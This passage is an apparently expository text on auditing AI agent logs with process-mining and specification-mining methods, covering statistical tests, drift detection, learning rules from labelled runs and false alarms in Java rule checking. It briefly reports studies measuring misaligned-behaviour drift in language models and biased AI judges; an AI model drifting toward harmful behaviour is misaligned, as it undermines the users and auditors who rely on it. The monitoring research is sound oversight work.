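A log of any realistic size may contain too few rare actions to show that a rule has changed. Suppose each log has five account deletions, and the agent checks identity before all five under the old model and before none under the new one. This is the largest difference possible, but its p-value is still 0.008. That would be convincing for a rule named in advance, but far too weak in a search through 3,800 rules. The shop should therefore write down its high-stakes rules before it looks at the new log, and test them separately from the rest.

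Hämäläinen and Webb describe hold-out evaluation for rules nobody thought of in advance. The analyst sets part of the data aside, searches the rest by any method, and tests only a few promising rules on the part set aside. If the shop picks ten rules, it has to correct for ten tests. But splitting the data weakens each test. With half the refunds, the refund rule has ten breaches against four, and its p-value rises to about 0.10. Testing the ten rules on the next month's runs would usually be better than dividing a log of this size.

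Some recent studies of AI systems take similar precautions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour and saw the clearest shifts in two of them. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results. *AgentDiff* (2026), which studies how rewording a task changes what agents do, fixes its categories in advance and tests them on an eleventh model without retuning. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, chose 20 pairs of coding-agent versions before collecting the main results, but acknowledges that a plan stored in a private repository gives weaker assurance than a public registration.

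### Comparing two versions of an agent

A small p-value indicates only that the two logs differ by more than chance, and the model may not be the reason. If the shop introduced the new model during a sale, that model may have handled more rushed customers. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing runs made under similar conditions. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) groups its agent runs by model, task and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) before analysing them. The shop could go further by giving both versions the same test requests.

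Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The shop could split its old log at random, run the whole comparison on the halves and count the "significant" rules. If two halves of the same log differ on 150 rules and the two models differ on 190, most of the 190 are probably noise. Splitting the old log by week instead would also show how much the results vary with the customers.

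*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same agent agree more on the sequence of tools (an average score of 0.87) than on details such as search queries and date formats (0.69). This favours temporal rules over rules about the contents of each call, although a search could still pick up plenty of variation between runs at 0.87.

A comparison may find no difference because it has too little data. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) therefore proposes three verdicts for tests of new agent versions: pass, fail and inconclusive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in success takes about 100 runs per scenario, or 5,000 runs for 50 scenarios. The shop's drop is only three points. Even with 400 refunds under each model and a single rule chosen in advance, a test at the 5% significance level would miss a real change of that size about one time in three.

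The comparison is less reliable if an AI judge has to decide whether a run kept a rule, for instance whether the agent's identity questions were adequate. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change, but Li's results suggest that they often aren't. Li tested three judges on coding agents and four on customer-service agents, and the errors of all seven depended on which agent had produced the work. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. A rule about recorded tool calls avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use one where it captures what the shop cares about.

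### Change within a single log

The shop knows when it changed the model, so it knows where to divide the log. In other cases, often nobody knows whether or when a process changed. Process miners call such a change "drift", and classical mining methods assume there is none.

In *Visual Drift Detection for Event Sequence Data of Business Processes*, Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2020) look for drift by measuring rules over time. Their program sorts the cases by starting time and cuts the log into overlapping windows. It measures every possible Declare rule in each window, which gives a curve for each rule. It then groups rules whose curves have similar shapes. An algorithm looks for points where the curves change abruptly, with a penalty for each extra change point so that it doesn't mark every small fluctuation. Separate tests look for slow trends and seasonal patterns. On three of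 four simulated logs with built-in changes, the program found every change and reported no false ones. On the fourth, it did so only after grouping the rules.

Yeshchenko and colleagues' real cases include the help desk of an Italian software company, with 4,579 tickets over four years. They used windows of 100 tickets, each starting 50 tickets after the last, and found three sudden changes, two of which an earlier method had also found. One group of rules, all involving the activity "Wait", drifted gradually until June 2012 and then changed in steady steps. The score for "Wait comes immediately after someone takes charge of the ticket" ranged from 9.4% to 69.6% and averaged 23.2%. The other Wait rules have similar ranges, so the simplest explanation is that staff changed how often they put tickets on hold.

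Other scores need more caution. The score for the rule that someone takes charge of a ticket immediately before scheduling an intervention ranges from 0% to 100%, but staff scheduled only five interventions in four years. Yeshchenko and colleagues define confidence so that it falls when activations (here, scheduled interventions) are rare. By that definition, no window of 100 tickets could score above 5%. The 100% is probably the share of activations that kept the rule, and the zeros are probably windows with no interventions. A drop from 100% to 0% may therefore mean only that no interventions were scheduled in that window.

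Splitting a log into windows also leaves less evidence for each measurement. A window of 100 runs from the invented log would contain about 40 refunds. A breach rate of 2% would produce an average of 0.8 breaches per window and a rate of 5% would produce two, so it would be hard to tell the two rates apart from a single window. Larger windows give steadier scores but make it harder to date a change. Yeshchenko and colleagues found that window size made little difference to their results and suggest about 60 windows per log. Researchers are still working on how to choose the size, for example in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025).

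Searching over time also multiplies the number of comparisons. The sepsis log has 3,424 possible rules and 39 windows, which gives more than 130,000 scores, and some will jump by chance. An analyst can treat a change point as a suggestion, look for an event that might explain it, such as a software update, and test the suspected rule on later runs.

### Logs that mix versions

If nobody notices that the agent changed, a miner treats the whole log as the work of one agent. Suppose that in another invented log, half the runs come from a version that always checks identity and writes a summary in 60% of runs. The other half come from a version that always writes a summary and checks identity in 60% of runs. Each rule holds in 80% of all runs, so a miner with an 80% threshold reports both, even though each version follows both rules together in only 60% of its runs.

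Mixing can also create a connection between two activities that are unrelated in every version. Suppose the shop changes the agent's prompt halfway through 1,000 invented runs, and the new prompt makes both summaries and customer surveys rare:

| Invented runs | With a summary | With a survey | With both | Confidence of "summary, so survey" | CPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, 500 runs | 450 | 450 | 405 | 90% | 0 |
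| Second prompt, 500 runs | 50 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| Mixed log, 1,000 runs | 500 | 500 | 410 | 82% | 0.64 |

Under either prompt, a summary makes a survey no more likely. In the mixed log, a summary appears to raise the chance of a survey from 50% to 82%, because it indicates which prompt was probably in use. A significance test won't remove this rule, since the association in the mixed log is real. Renaming a tool has a similar effect. The old and new names never appear in the same run, so the miner would report a rule against using both, even though no one set one.

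The shop may not know that its log is mixed. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of hosted models update the weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers' programs call. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

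A model's settings can also affect its behavior. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers barely changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A log should therefore record each run's reasoning setting, along with the exact model, prompt and tool versions.

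*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent when its model version changes, discarding the baseline of normal behaviour and building a new one before the agent returns to work. Otherwise, comparisons with the old baseline can raise false alarms or give false assurance. This makes sense for rules mined from the old model's runs, but the shop's written refund policy still applies when the model changes, so the shop can keep testing that rule throughout.

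Separating the versions leaves less evidence about each one. If two of the five account deletions in the original log came before a prompt change and three after, the upper limits on the breach rate would be 78% and 63%, instead of 45% for all five together.

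## Learning rules from runs marked good or bad

An agent's log records what the agent did, but not what the shop forbids. Suppose that in the invented log, none of the five runs with an account deletion contains a refund. The shop may forbid the combination, or the agent may never have had reason to do both. Of the 1,000 runs, 600 have no refund, so if deletions and refunds were unrelated, five such runs would all lack a refund about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

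One way to deal with this is to assume that whatever never happens is forbidden. Another is to have someone mark runs as good or bad and then look for rules that separate the two groups. People often cite a 1967 mathematical result as proof that only the second approach can work, but it proves less than that.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold studied how a learner could identify a language from examples, where a language is a set of permitted sequences. A process is a language in this sense, and its permitted traces are the sequences. The learner sees only permitted sequences, one at a time and in any order, until each has appeared at least once. After each example it guesses the language, and it succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it.

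Suppose a learner has to find out whether a shop limits the number of reminders its agent may send in a run, and what the limit is. At first, every run in the log contains at most one reminder. A competent learner must at some point settle on a limit of one, because that may be the truth. Then runs with two reminders appear, and after the learner settles on two, runs with three appear. If this continues forever, the shop has no limit, but the learner keeps revising its guess and never settles on that answer. If it guesses "no limit" early and sticks to it, it will be wrong whenever the shop has a limit.

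Gold proved that no learner can succeed with any collection of languages that contains such an endless chain, each language larger than the last, along with the language that combines them all. Marked examples remove this difficulty because, if the limit is three reminders, the learner will eventually see a run that has four and is marked as forbidden.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. The theorem concerns collections of languages, so it doesn't make any single language unlearnable, however complex. It also covers every possible learner, including one that treats a sequence's absence as evidence against that sequence. But under its definition of learning, the learner must succeed exactly for every possible order of examples, with no time limit. Johnson compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what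 calculators can compute but causes them no trouble in practice.

*Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (Chesani, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2021) cites Gold for the claim that perfect accuracy requires both positive and negative examples. That claim is too strong for Declare, where a fixed list of activities and templates gives a finite number of rules. A miner that keeps every unbroken rule will eventually reach the right set, because every false rule will be broken by some permitted run.

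This works only if every permitted run eventually appears and no forbidden run ever does. An agent's log meets neither condition. The agent may never do some of the things it is permitted to do, and eight of its refunds may be breaches. For an auditor, these two problems matter more than Gold's theorem.

### Assuming that the log shows everything

A closed-world miner treats any behaviour that never appears in the log as forbidden. Some of the clearest examples come from research on Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs, a modelling language similar to Declare. In a DCR graph, one activity can be a condition for another, require it to happen later, or switch it on or off. The algorithm in *Declarative Process Mining for DCR Graphs* (2017) starts by assuming every possible constraint holds, then removes those the log violates.

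A short log leaves too many possible constraints unbroken. *DisCoveR* (Back, Slaats and colleagues, 2020) used data from a 2019 contest with ten processes and only 40 training traces for each. One process has 45 activities, which make 2,025 ordered pairs. Its traces have about 17 events each, so one event directly follows another only about 650 times in the log. For at least two-thirds of the pairs, the log would therefore never break a ban on the second activity coming immediately after the first, whatever the real rules are.

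Back and colleagues compared three miners on 900 new traces, about half of them permitted:

| Miner | Constraints per process | Permitted traces accepted | Forbidden traces accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 DCR miner | 641 to 2,376 | 27 | 20 | about 50% |
| MINERful, at five settings | 89 to 499 | 429 to 452 | 47 to 96 | 89% to 92% |
| DisCoveR | 136 to 447 | 448 | 30 | 96% |

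The 2017 miner rejected nearly all traces, including about 94% of the permitted ones. Like the 2017 miner, DisCoveR builds a model that accepts every training trace, but it infers fewer rules from what is absent from those traces. It looks for a few specific patterns, such as an activity that never occurs twice. It also limits how many exclusions of certain kinds it adds for each activity, and deletes constraints that others seem to make unnecessary, even if the model then accepts some forbidden traces.

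So a miner can do very well without negative examples. The contest favours this approach, however, because a known model determined which traces were permitted. An agent also has habits, which leave the same gaps in a log as prohibitions do. And since DisCoveR accepts every training trace, it would miss the refund rule because of the eight exceptions, as would any miner that requires 100% confidence.

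DCR Solutions, a Danish company that sells modelling software, avoids some of these problems when it uses DisCoveR. Its program suggests constraints, and its consultants ask the client about them, for instance whether staff need approval before they provide documentation. The client can then reject a constraint that only reflects a coincidence. An auditor could ask the shop's staff about mined rules in the same way.

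### Where negative examples come from

Maggi and colleagues objected in 2012 to methods that need negative examples, because ordinary logs seldom contain them. Goedertier, Martens and colleagues had already tried generating negative examples artificially in *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (2009). But a program that marks an event as forbidden at some point in a trace because it never saw the event there again relies on the closed-world assumption.

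A better approach is to label the runs already in the log as good or bad. If somebody can do this, the log doesn't need a separate supply of forbidden runs. *Weighing the Pros and Cons* (Debois, Slaats and Back, 2021) reports finding negative examples in industry. For Chesani and colleagues, the bad runs can be any group that the user wants to tell apart from the rest, such as breaches, slow cases or rare sequences. This makes labels much easier to obtain, but the learned rules reflect norms only to the extent that the labels do.

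### Finding rules that reject the bad runs

NegDis, a method by Chesani and colleagues, looks for a small set of Declare constraints that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one. The user can supply known constraints, such as a written policy, and the program adds to them. For example, suppose ⟨a, b⟩ is good, ⟨a⟩, ⟨b⟩ and ⟨b, a⟩ are bad, and only the existence and response templates are available. Two constraints are then enough. Existence requires a to occur, which rejects ⟨b⟩, and response requires every a to be followed eventually by b, which rejects ⟨a⟩ and ⟨b, a⟩.

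1. The program lists every possible constraint: *a* occurs, *b* occurs, *b* follows every *a*, and *a* follows every *b*.
2. It drops the constraints that a good trace breaks. Here that removes "*a* follows every *b*".
3. For each bad trace, it finds the remaining constraints that the trace breaks. Chesani and colleagues call these the trace's "sheriffs".
4. It looks for sets of constraints that include at least one sheriff for every bad trace, and chooses among them by a criterion that the user sets.

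| Bad trace | Constraints that reject it |
|---|---|
| ⟨a⟩ | *b* occurs; *b* follows every *a* |
| ⟨b⟩ | *a* occurs |
| ⟨b, a⟩ | *b* follows every *a* |

Only "*a* occurs" rejects the second trace and only "*b* follows every *a*" rejects the third, so the program needs both. Together they also reject the first. Adding "*b* occurs" would change nothing, because the other two already imply it.

Usually several sets would work, and the program chooses between them based on the user's preference. A user who wants a general model gets one that forbids as little as possible beyond the bad traces. Checking this exactly would take too long, so the program compares the constraints that each set implies. It treats one set as more general than another if the other implies all the same constraints and at least one more. A user who wants a simple model gets the set that implies the fewest constraints,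 or the shortest of these if there is a tie.

One of the paper's examples shows how much this choice matters. With the shop's activities substituted for the example's letters, the good trace is ⟨verify_identity, issue_refund, close_ticket⟩ and the bad one is ⟨issue_refund, verify_identity⟩. The available templates require either that an activity occurs or that a trace starts with it.

| Preference | Rules chosen |
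|---|---|
| General | either "the agent closes the ticket" or "the run starts with an identity check" |
| Simple | "the agent closes the ticket" |
| Specific | "the run starts with an identity check", "the agent issues a refund" and "the agent closes the ticket" |

The simple model separates the two runs perfectly but has nothing to do with the order of check and refund. The program selects it because starting with a check also implies that a check occurs, which adds one implied constraint. Adding the precedence template would make the shop's real rule available, but the ticket rule would still fit just as well. Ruling it out takes another run, such as a bad one that closes the ticket. Preferring simple rules makes the result easier to read but provides no evidence about which rule the shop has.

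### Compliance labels and duration labels

Chesani and colleagues first tested NegDis on simulated loan applications. They generated 64,000 traces that followed a model and 25,600 that broke one of its rules, which required the bank to assess a loan's risk before the applicant's eligibility. NegDis found exactly that rule in about three and a half minutes. In a second test with a different broken rule, it found a rule that was logically consistent with the original. The Declare Miner, using only the good traces, returned 514 constraints. These also separated the two groups, but an analyst would have to work out which ones mattered.

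They then used three real logs. An expert had marked each case in an Italian cervical cancer screening log as compliant or non-compliant with the screening protocol. In the hospital sepsis log and the Dutch loan log, cases shorter than the mean or median duration counted as good and the rest as bad.

| Log and label | Good / bad traces | Smallest set of rules | Bad traces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
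| Cancer screening, expert's verdict | 55 / 102 | 4 | 100% |
| Sepsis, mean duration | 838 / 212 | 8 | 4.25% |
| Sepsis, median duration | 525 / 525 | 14 | 26.86% |
| Loans, mean duration | 8,160 / 4,927 | 12 | 1.42% |
| Loans, median duration | 6,544 / 6,543 | 22 | 36.59% |

Four rules reproduced the expert's verdict on all 157 cases, while sets of up to 22 rules rejected fewer than 40% of the slow cases. Chesani and colleagues explain that compliance with the protocol depends on which steps happen and in what order, which Declare can express, but duration often depends on something else. If a fast patient and a slow one went through the same steps in the same order, no rule about the steps can accept one and reject the other.

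Despite the 100% screening result, the expert's non-compliance labels narrow down the protocol without identifying it. NegDis stops after 20 models, and it reached that limit, so at least 20 sets of rules fit the expert's labels on all 157 cases. These sets may classify a new case differently.

On each of the five sets of labels, the Declare Miner's full list of unbroken rules (202 to 532 of them) rejected the same share of bad traces as NegDis. This is expected because NegDis picks its rules from those that no good trace breaks. NegDis produces a much shorter list, which may also classify new cases more accurately, since a long list is more likely to reject a good run that wasn't used to learn the rules. But the evidence for better accuracy is weak. When the researchers held back a fifth of the screening cases at a time, NegDis classified up to 97.57% of them correctly and the Declare Miner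 96.79%, a difference of about one case in 157.

If a reviewer mistakenly marks one unchecked refund as good, NegDis drops the refund rule in its second step, however many other runs support it. The program also ignores how often a trace occurs, so a single mistake counts as much as a hundred correct labels for another sequence. Chesani and colleagues note that users can instead require a rule to hold in only a percentage of the good traces, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

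### When good and bad runs look the same

When runs are labelled by outcome, the same sequence of steps often appears in both the good and the bad group. Norouzifar and van der Aalst (2025), in *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, give the example of a warehouse where staff pick the items, assemble the package and print a label. An order is good if it arrives on time.

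| Order of work | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Pick first, then the other two in either order | 200 | 0 |
| Assemble first, then the other two in either order | 100 | 100 |
| Label first, then the other two in either order | 0 | 200 |

No rule about the order of steps can separate all 300 on-time deliveries from all 300 late ones. But deliveries that start with picking are always on time, and those that start with the label are always late. The method therefore looks for groups of traces in which one outcome dominates and draws a separate flowchart for each.

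The program records whether each trace keeps, breaks or never activates each Declare rule. It trains many decision trees to predict the outcome from these records. Each path through a tree becomes a combined rule, such as "picking never comes after labelling or after assembly". A regression then gives each combined rule a weight and sets most of the weights to zero. The program groups rules that cover nearly the same traces and keeps the rule with the largest weight in each group.

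On held-out cases from three real logs, the regression predicted the label correctly 74%, 83% and 95% of the time. The labels were again based on how long each case took. In a log of loan applications from 2012, the desirable cases took 4 to 28 days and the undesirable ones took longer. In the other two logs, the longer cases were desirable, meaning those that took more than 28 days for another set of loan applications and more than one day for hospital bills.

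Accuracy was highest on the hospital billing log, where the most heavily weighted rule is that the case ends with the activity "NEW". This holds for 89% of the undesirable cases and almost none of the desirable ones. These are presumably bills that somebody opened but never took further, which would explain why they lasted less than a day. In the 2012 loan log, the groups typical of undesirable cases consist of cancelled applications, in which neither the applicant nor the bank has broken a rule.

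Norouzifar and van der Aalst also warn against interpreting a single rule's weight. In one log, two rules that cover similar traces have weights with opposite signs, probably because they overlap so much. Outcome-guided discovery is useful for finding what goes along with a result, but the label doesn't settle whether anyone ought to behave differently.

### Learning norms from sanctions

In research on multi-agent systems, norm identification means working out a group's norms by watching its members. A software agent that joins a new group may see the other agents punish each other. Savarimuthu and colleagues (2010) used these punishments as marks and looked for the behaviour that tends to come before them.

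Suppose a supervisor in the invented shop reverses six of the eight unchecked refunds but only four of the 392 checked ones. This sanction follows 75% of unchecked refunds and about 1% of checked ones. That is better evidence of a norm than the refund rule's 98% confidence, because the supervisor reacted to the exceptions.

Cranefield and colleagues (2016) use Bayes' rule to compare candidate norms. Suppose the supervisor reverses only three of the eight unchecked refunds. There are two hypotheses:

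- The shop requires a check, and supervisors reverse half of the refunds that lack one. The chance of exactly three reversals in eight is 22%.
- The shop has no such norm, and supervisors reverse 1% of refunds for unrelated reasons. The chance is 0.005%.

The first hypothesis predicts the observation about 4,100 times better. An auditor who thought such a norm 100 times less likely than no norm should now think it about 41 times more likely than no norm. If the supervisor had reversed none of the eight, the evidence would favour the second hypothesis by about 236 to 1. But that would be evidence only against a norm enforced half the time, so the shop may still have a policy that nobody enforces.

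The calculation can only compare hypotheses that somebody has thought of. If the three reversed refunds were also the three largest, a norm against large refunds without approval might explain them just as well. We also can't infer a norm from sanctions if nobody breaks it. The agent checked identity before all five account deletions, so the logs contain no sanction for skipping the check.

### Language models as observers

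*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn norms from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. A small model, the newcomer, joined two other models in discussing difficult exam questions. The group followed a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with a made-up word. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others withheld their reasoning and answered only "No response." The 48 norms were arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't rely on norms from its training.

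A newcomer with a record of its last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when a much stronger model wrote its messages. It did considerably better when the researchers added a component that analyzed the group's messages and edited the newcomer's drafts to match them. Performance still varied a lot with the type of norm and the model.

The researchers then gave individual members of the group quirks that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, while the quirks were another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The component's description of the norm required all four. In general, the better a model followed the real norm, the more quirks it copied. Components that compared accepted messages with refused ones copied somewhat fewer quirks, but they still copied some.

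Wynn and colleagues also gave imitation a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and introducing long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Norm-following and accuracy on the exam questions both fell steeply in nearly all versions, by more than half for the model that had previously done best. A selective learner would have dropped the quirks and kept the norm. Human children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

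The refusals in this experiment gave no reason, which made the task harder. The models' mistake still resembles that of a closed-world miner, which turns every regularity into a rule. An auditor who asks a language model to infer an agent's norms from its logs should expect it to list some habits as norms, and can check each one by looking for runs where the agent did not follow it and went unpunished.

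### Choosing marks for an agent log

A shop has several possible sources of marks for its agent's runs:

| Mark | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | the run produced the intended result | the agent may have broken a rule to get there |
| User correction | the customer objected or asked for a change | customers seldom object to a breach in their favour |
| Refused permission | software or a person blocked an action | the block may be a fault or an outdated setting |
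| Reviewer label | somebody compared the run with the policy | reviewers make mistakes and can read only some of the runs |

Task success is usually the cheapest mark, and it suits other purposes, such as predicting which runs will fail. As evidence of a norm it can be worse than useless. Suppose the shop counts a run as a success if the customer receives the refund, and gives NegDis these three invented runs:

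- ⟨verify_identity, issue_refund, close_ticket⟩, a success.
- ⟨issue_refund, close_ticket⟩, also a success, although the agent skipped the check.
- ⟨verify_identity, close_ticket⟩, a failure. The customer didn't pass the check, so the agent rightly refused to pay.

The second run is marked good but breaks the real rule, which removes that rule from the candidates. The existence, response and precedence templates yield three constraints that both good runs satisfy and the bad run violates. They require a refund in every run, a refund after every identity check, and a refund before the agent closes the ticket. Any of them would require the agent to refund a customer who had failed the check.

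A better definition of success would correct the third label but not necessarily the second, because a test of the end result, like the one Yao and colleagues use, can pass a run that skipped a required step. The test would have to include the rule to catch the skipped step, and then there would be no need to mine the rule from the logs.

User corrections are biased against the checks a shop needs. A customer will complain about an agent that asks for identification three times, but rarely about one that pays a refund without asking for any. If the shop marked runs as bad because customers complained, it might learn that identity checks are wrong. A correction from the account's real owner, who notices that a refund went to someone else, is far more informative, but it may come weeks after the run ended.

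Refused permissions are more precise than labels on whole runs because each refusal concerns one action at one moment. A refusal by a supervisor resembles the sanctions in the multi-agent research, while a refusal by the refund tool may only show that there is a technical restriction. The log should therefore record who or what refused, and why. Refusals occur only when the agent attempts an action that somebody has thought to control, so an action that goes through may be permitted or may just have no control on it.

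Reviewer labels come closest to the expert's verdicts in the screening log, and are the best evidence of the four if the reviewers know the policy. The shop can't have somebody read every run, but it can choose the most informative ones: all eight unchecked refunds, all five account deletions, and a random sample of the rest. If a reviewer marks only one run as bad, any peculiarity of that run could become a rule, so it helps to find several breaches of the same kind.

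Reviewers should also record which action was wrong and which rule it broke. If they only mark the whole run as good or bad, many different rules can fit the marks, as the screening log shows. If two of the eight unchecked refunds turn out to be legitimate because of a product recall, the reviewer should mark them as good and add the recall to the log. A miner can then search for a rule that requires a check except during a recall, instead of only counting the two runs as evidence against the refund rule.

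## False alarms from mined rules in 200 Java projects

Software engineers began mining temporal rules from programs at about the same time as process miners. They call this specification mining, where a specification is a rule for using a piece of code correctly. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) extracted such rules from source code, and *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) extracted them from traces of running programs. The example in *Mining Specifications* is a server program that opens a network socket, uses it and closes it, except on one path where it exits too early and leaves the socket open. If the program seldom takes that path, most traces show the right order, so a miner can learn the rule from them and a checking tool can then find the faulty path. This assumes that common behaviour is correct, which Ammons and colleagues think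 reasonable for a program that has passed some tests.

*How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) tested how well such rules find bugs by checking 200 open-source Java projects against 199 of them. Other researchers had written 182 by hand from the documentation of Java's standard library and mined the other 17 from traces. A monitoring tool, JavaMOP, reported each place in the code that broke a rule while tests ran. The projects came with 18,065 tests, and a generator produced another 2,135,081, which the study used only with the hand-written rules.

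Every project passed its own tests, so the violations came from programs that seemed to work. Two reviewers classified most violations independently, and a third confirmed the suspected bugs. The researchers then sent fixes to the projects' developers, who decided whether to accept them. Inspecting the violations and preparing the fixes took about 1,200 hours.

| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
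|---|---|---|
| Rules checked | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| Real bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| False-alarm rate | 530 of 640 (82.81%) | 186 of 190 (97.89%) |
| Rules that found a bug | 11 | 3 |

The abstract gives the false-alarm rates as shares of 652 and 200 violations, but the rates exclude violations that were too hard to classify. The 114 real violations come from 97 separate bugs, because some projects share the same faulty library. Developers had already fixed two of these bugs, and Legunsen and colleagues reported the other 95. In the 2016 paper, developers had accepted 74 fixes and rejected three, and 18 were pending. The extended version, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, 2019), lists 76 accepted fixes and gives the same false-alarm rates.

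The mined rules found four bugs, only one of which the hand-written rules had missed. The fix for that bug was still pending in 2019.

The extended version adds a second study, of 18 larger projects and 161 hand-written rules. About 87% of the violations that the reviewers could classify were false alarms, though the paper's figures vary slightly. The developers also disagreed with the reviewers more often. They had accepted 13 fixes and rejected 16, and many were still pending. Fifteen of the rejections came from one project, whose developers thought the extra checks would clutter their code.

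The 82.81% understates the false-alarm rate of the hand-written rules, because Legunsen and colleagues did not inspect violations of 21 rules that they judged broken or unable to find real bugs. Those rules account for about 4,700 violations in the projects' own tests. If all of those violations were false alarms, the rate for the hand-written rules would be about 98%, the same as for the mined ones.

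### Why correct code broke the rules

The rule with the most violations is also the standard example in research on specification mining. A Java iterator returns the items of a collection one at a time, and the rule requires a program to check that there is a next item before requesting it. This prevents requests for items that don't exist, but the check is unnecessary if the program has already checked the collection's size or just added an item. Of the 154 violations that the reviewers could classify, 150 were false alarms. The shop's refund rule has the same weakness if some customers verify themselves by logging in.

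Other rules were too broad. One forbids changing a map, a table of keys and values, while the program is looping through it. Adding a key during the loop can cause an error, but the rule also forbids updating the value of an existing key, which is safe. All nine violations of this rule were false alarms. Two more rules concern closing a data stream when this has no effect, for instance because the stream is already closed. They produced 113 false alarms, about a fifth of the total for hand-written rules, and none of their violations did any harm.

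Sometimes the program did what the rule required, but the monitor failed to detect it. One rule requires a program to flush a stream, which means writing out any data still waiting in memory, before reading the result. The monitor detected a flush only when the program called it in certain ways, so it reported a violation in a project that had flushed the stream in another way. Checking agent logs would produce the same kind of false alarm if the shop added a second identity tool and nobody updated the rule.

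The mined rules had these faults and at least one of their own. A mined version of the iterator rule did not allow a program to check twice in a row for a next item, although doing so is harmless. The traces used to mine the rule presumably contained no repeated checks.

Severity labels did not help identify the reliable rules. In the main study, 91% of the violations of rules labelled "error" were false alarms, compared with 77% for rules labelled "warning". In the second study, the rates were 80% for "error" and 88% for "warning".

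### How much 17 rules can show

The 17 mined rules are a small and unusual sample. Legunsen and colleagues requested the mined rules from 17 papers and received five sets. They chose the largest set that was easy to convert, which had 223 rules, and dropped 206 of them after a brief inspection. Some were too large to understand, some covered graphics libraries that few of the projects used, and others imposed an order on unrelated steps. The remaining 17 all come from one research group, and the inspection had already removed many poor rules.

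The mined iterator rule must have produced 103 of the 190 classified violations, because no other count fits the published rates for the three mined rules that found bugs. Excluding it hardly changes the false-alarm rate, since 85 of the remaining 87 violations are false alarms, but 87 violations are weak evidence about specification mining in general. Earlier studies of mined rules had reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 73.9%, mostly without asking developers to confirm the bugs.

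A false-alarm rate also differs from the share of rules that are wrong. If seven of the eight unchecked refunds in the invented log turned out to be legitimate, the false-alarm rate would be 88%, even though the rule describes the agent's behaviour very well. A rule with high confidence can still produce mostly false alarms, because confidence depends only on how many exceptions there are, whether or not they are legitimate.

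In *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd* (Sun, Brown and colleagues, 2019), three experts judged every rule that six templates could produce for three Java classes. They found 134 of the 1,998 candidates true, or 7%. None of the true rules requires that one call always be followed by another, because a program can stop after any call. A rule counts as true only if breaking it causes an error or is impossible in Java, so a duty whose neglect causes no error doesn't count.

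### Breaking a rule on purpose

An analyst who wants fewer false rules can test each one before using it. Gabel and Su, in *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012), start from the idea that a true rule is one the program needs in order to work correctly. If a program can break the rule and still work, the rule is false. For a rule that call *a* comes before call *b*, their tool does the following:

1. It runs the program's tests without changing anything, to confirm that the program makes both calls, keeps the rule and behaves much the same each time.
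2. It finds the smallest delay that breaks the rule, usually by holding back *a* until *b* has finished. If the program needs a result from *a* in the meantime, the tool supplies a substitute value.
3. It runs the tests again on the altered program. If they pass, the tool rejects the rule.

In one program, a test object always called "reset" before "execute". Reversing the order crashed the program, so the rule was real. Another program always marked a file as an archive before setting whether it was a symbolic link. Every test still passed when those two steps were reversed, so the order was a coincidence.

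Gabel and Su tried the method on 7,848 rules that a miner had found in ten Java programs:

| Result of the experiment | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool could not break the rule | 963 | 12% |
| The program crashed before reaching *b* | 1,845 | 24% |
| The program broke the rule and passed its tests | 4,303 | 55% |
| The program broke the rule and then crashed or failed its tests | 737 | 9% |

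They classify the first three groups as probably false. They acknowledge that this conclusion is weak for the second group, because the program never reached the point where it would have broken the rule. Of the 5,040 rules that the tool tested, 85% were unnecessary. The unnecessary rules included many that the programs followed often and many that they followed rarely, which is direct evidence against treating common behaviour as required.

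Of the 737 rules that were probably true, 476 caused no crash when broken, only wrong results later. For example, a search program that saved its changes after closing its index corrupted the index without warning. A miner that looked only for immediate crashes would have missed these rules.

The method rejects a real rule if the tests don't detect the damage from breaking it. Gabel and Su inspected 25 rejected rules at random and found no mistakes, which puts an upper limit of about 11% on the error rate, so nearly 500 of the 4,303 could still be real rules. The method can also accept a false rule if the delay disrupts something unrelated or the program never uses a legitimate alternative. The experiment took two weeks of computing time.

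Kang and Lo's *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) changes the tests rather than the program. Their tool mines rules from an initial set of tests, then searches for new tests in which the program breaks those rules. This should eliminate rules that held only because the first tests were too similar. They report that the resulting models are more accurate than those of existing miners.

### Rerunning an agent under changed conditions

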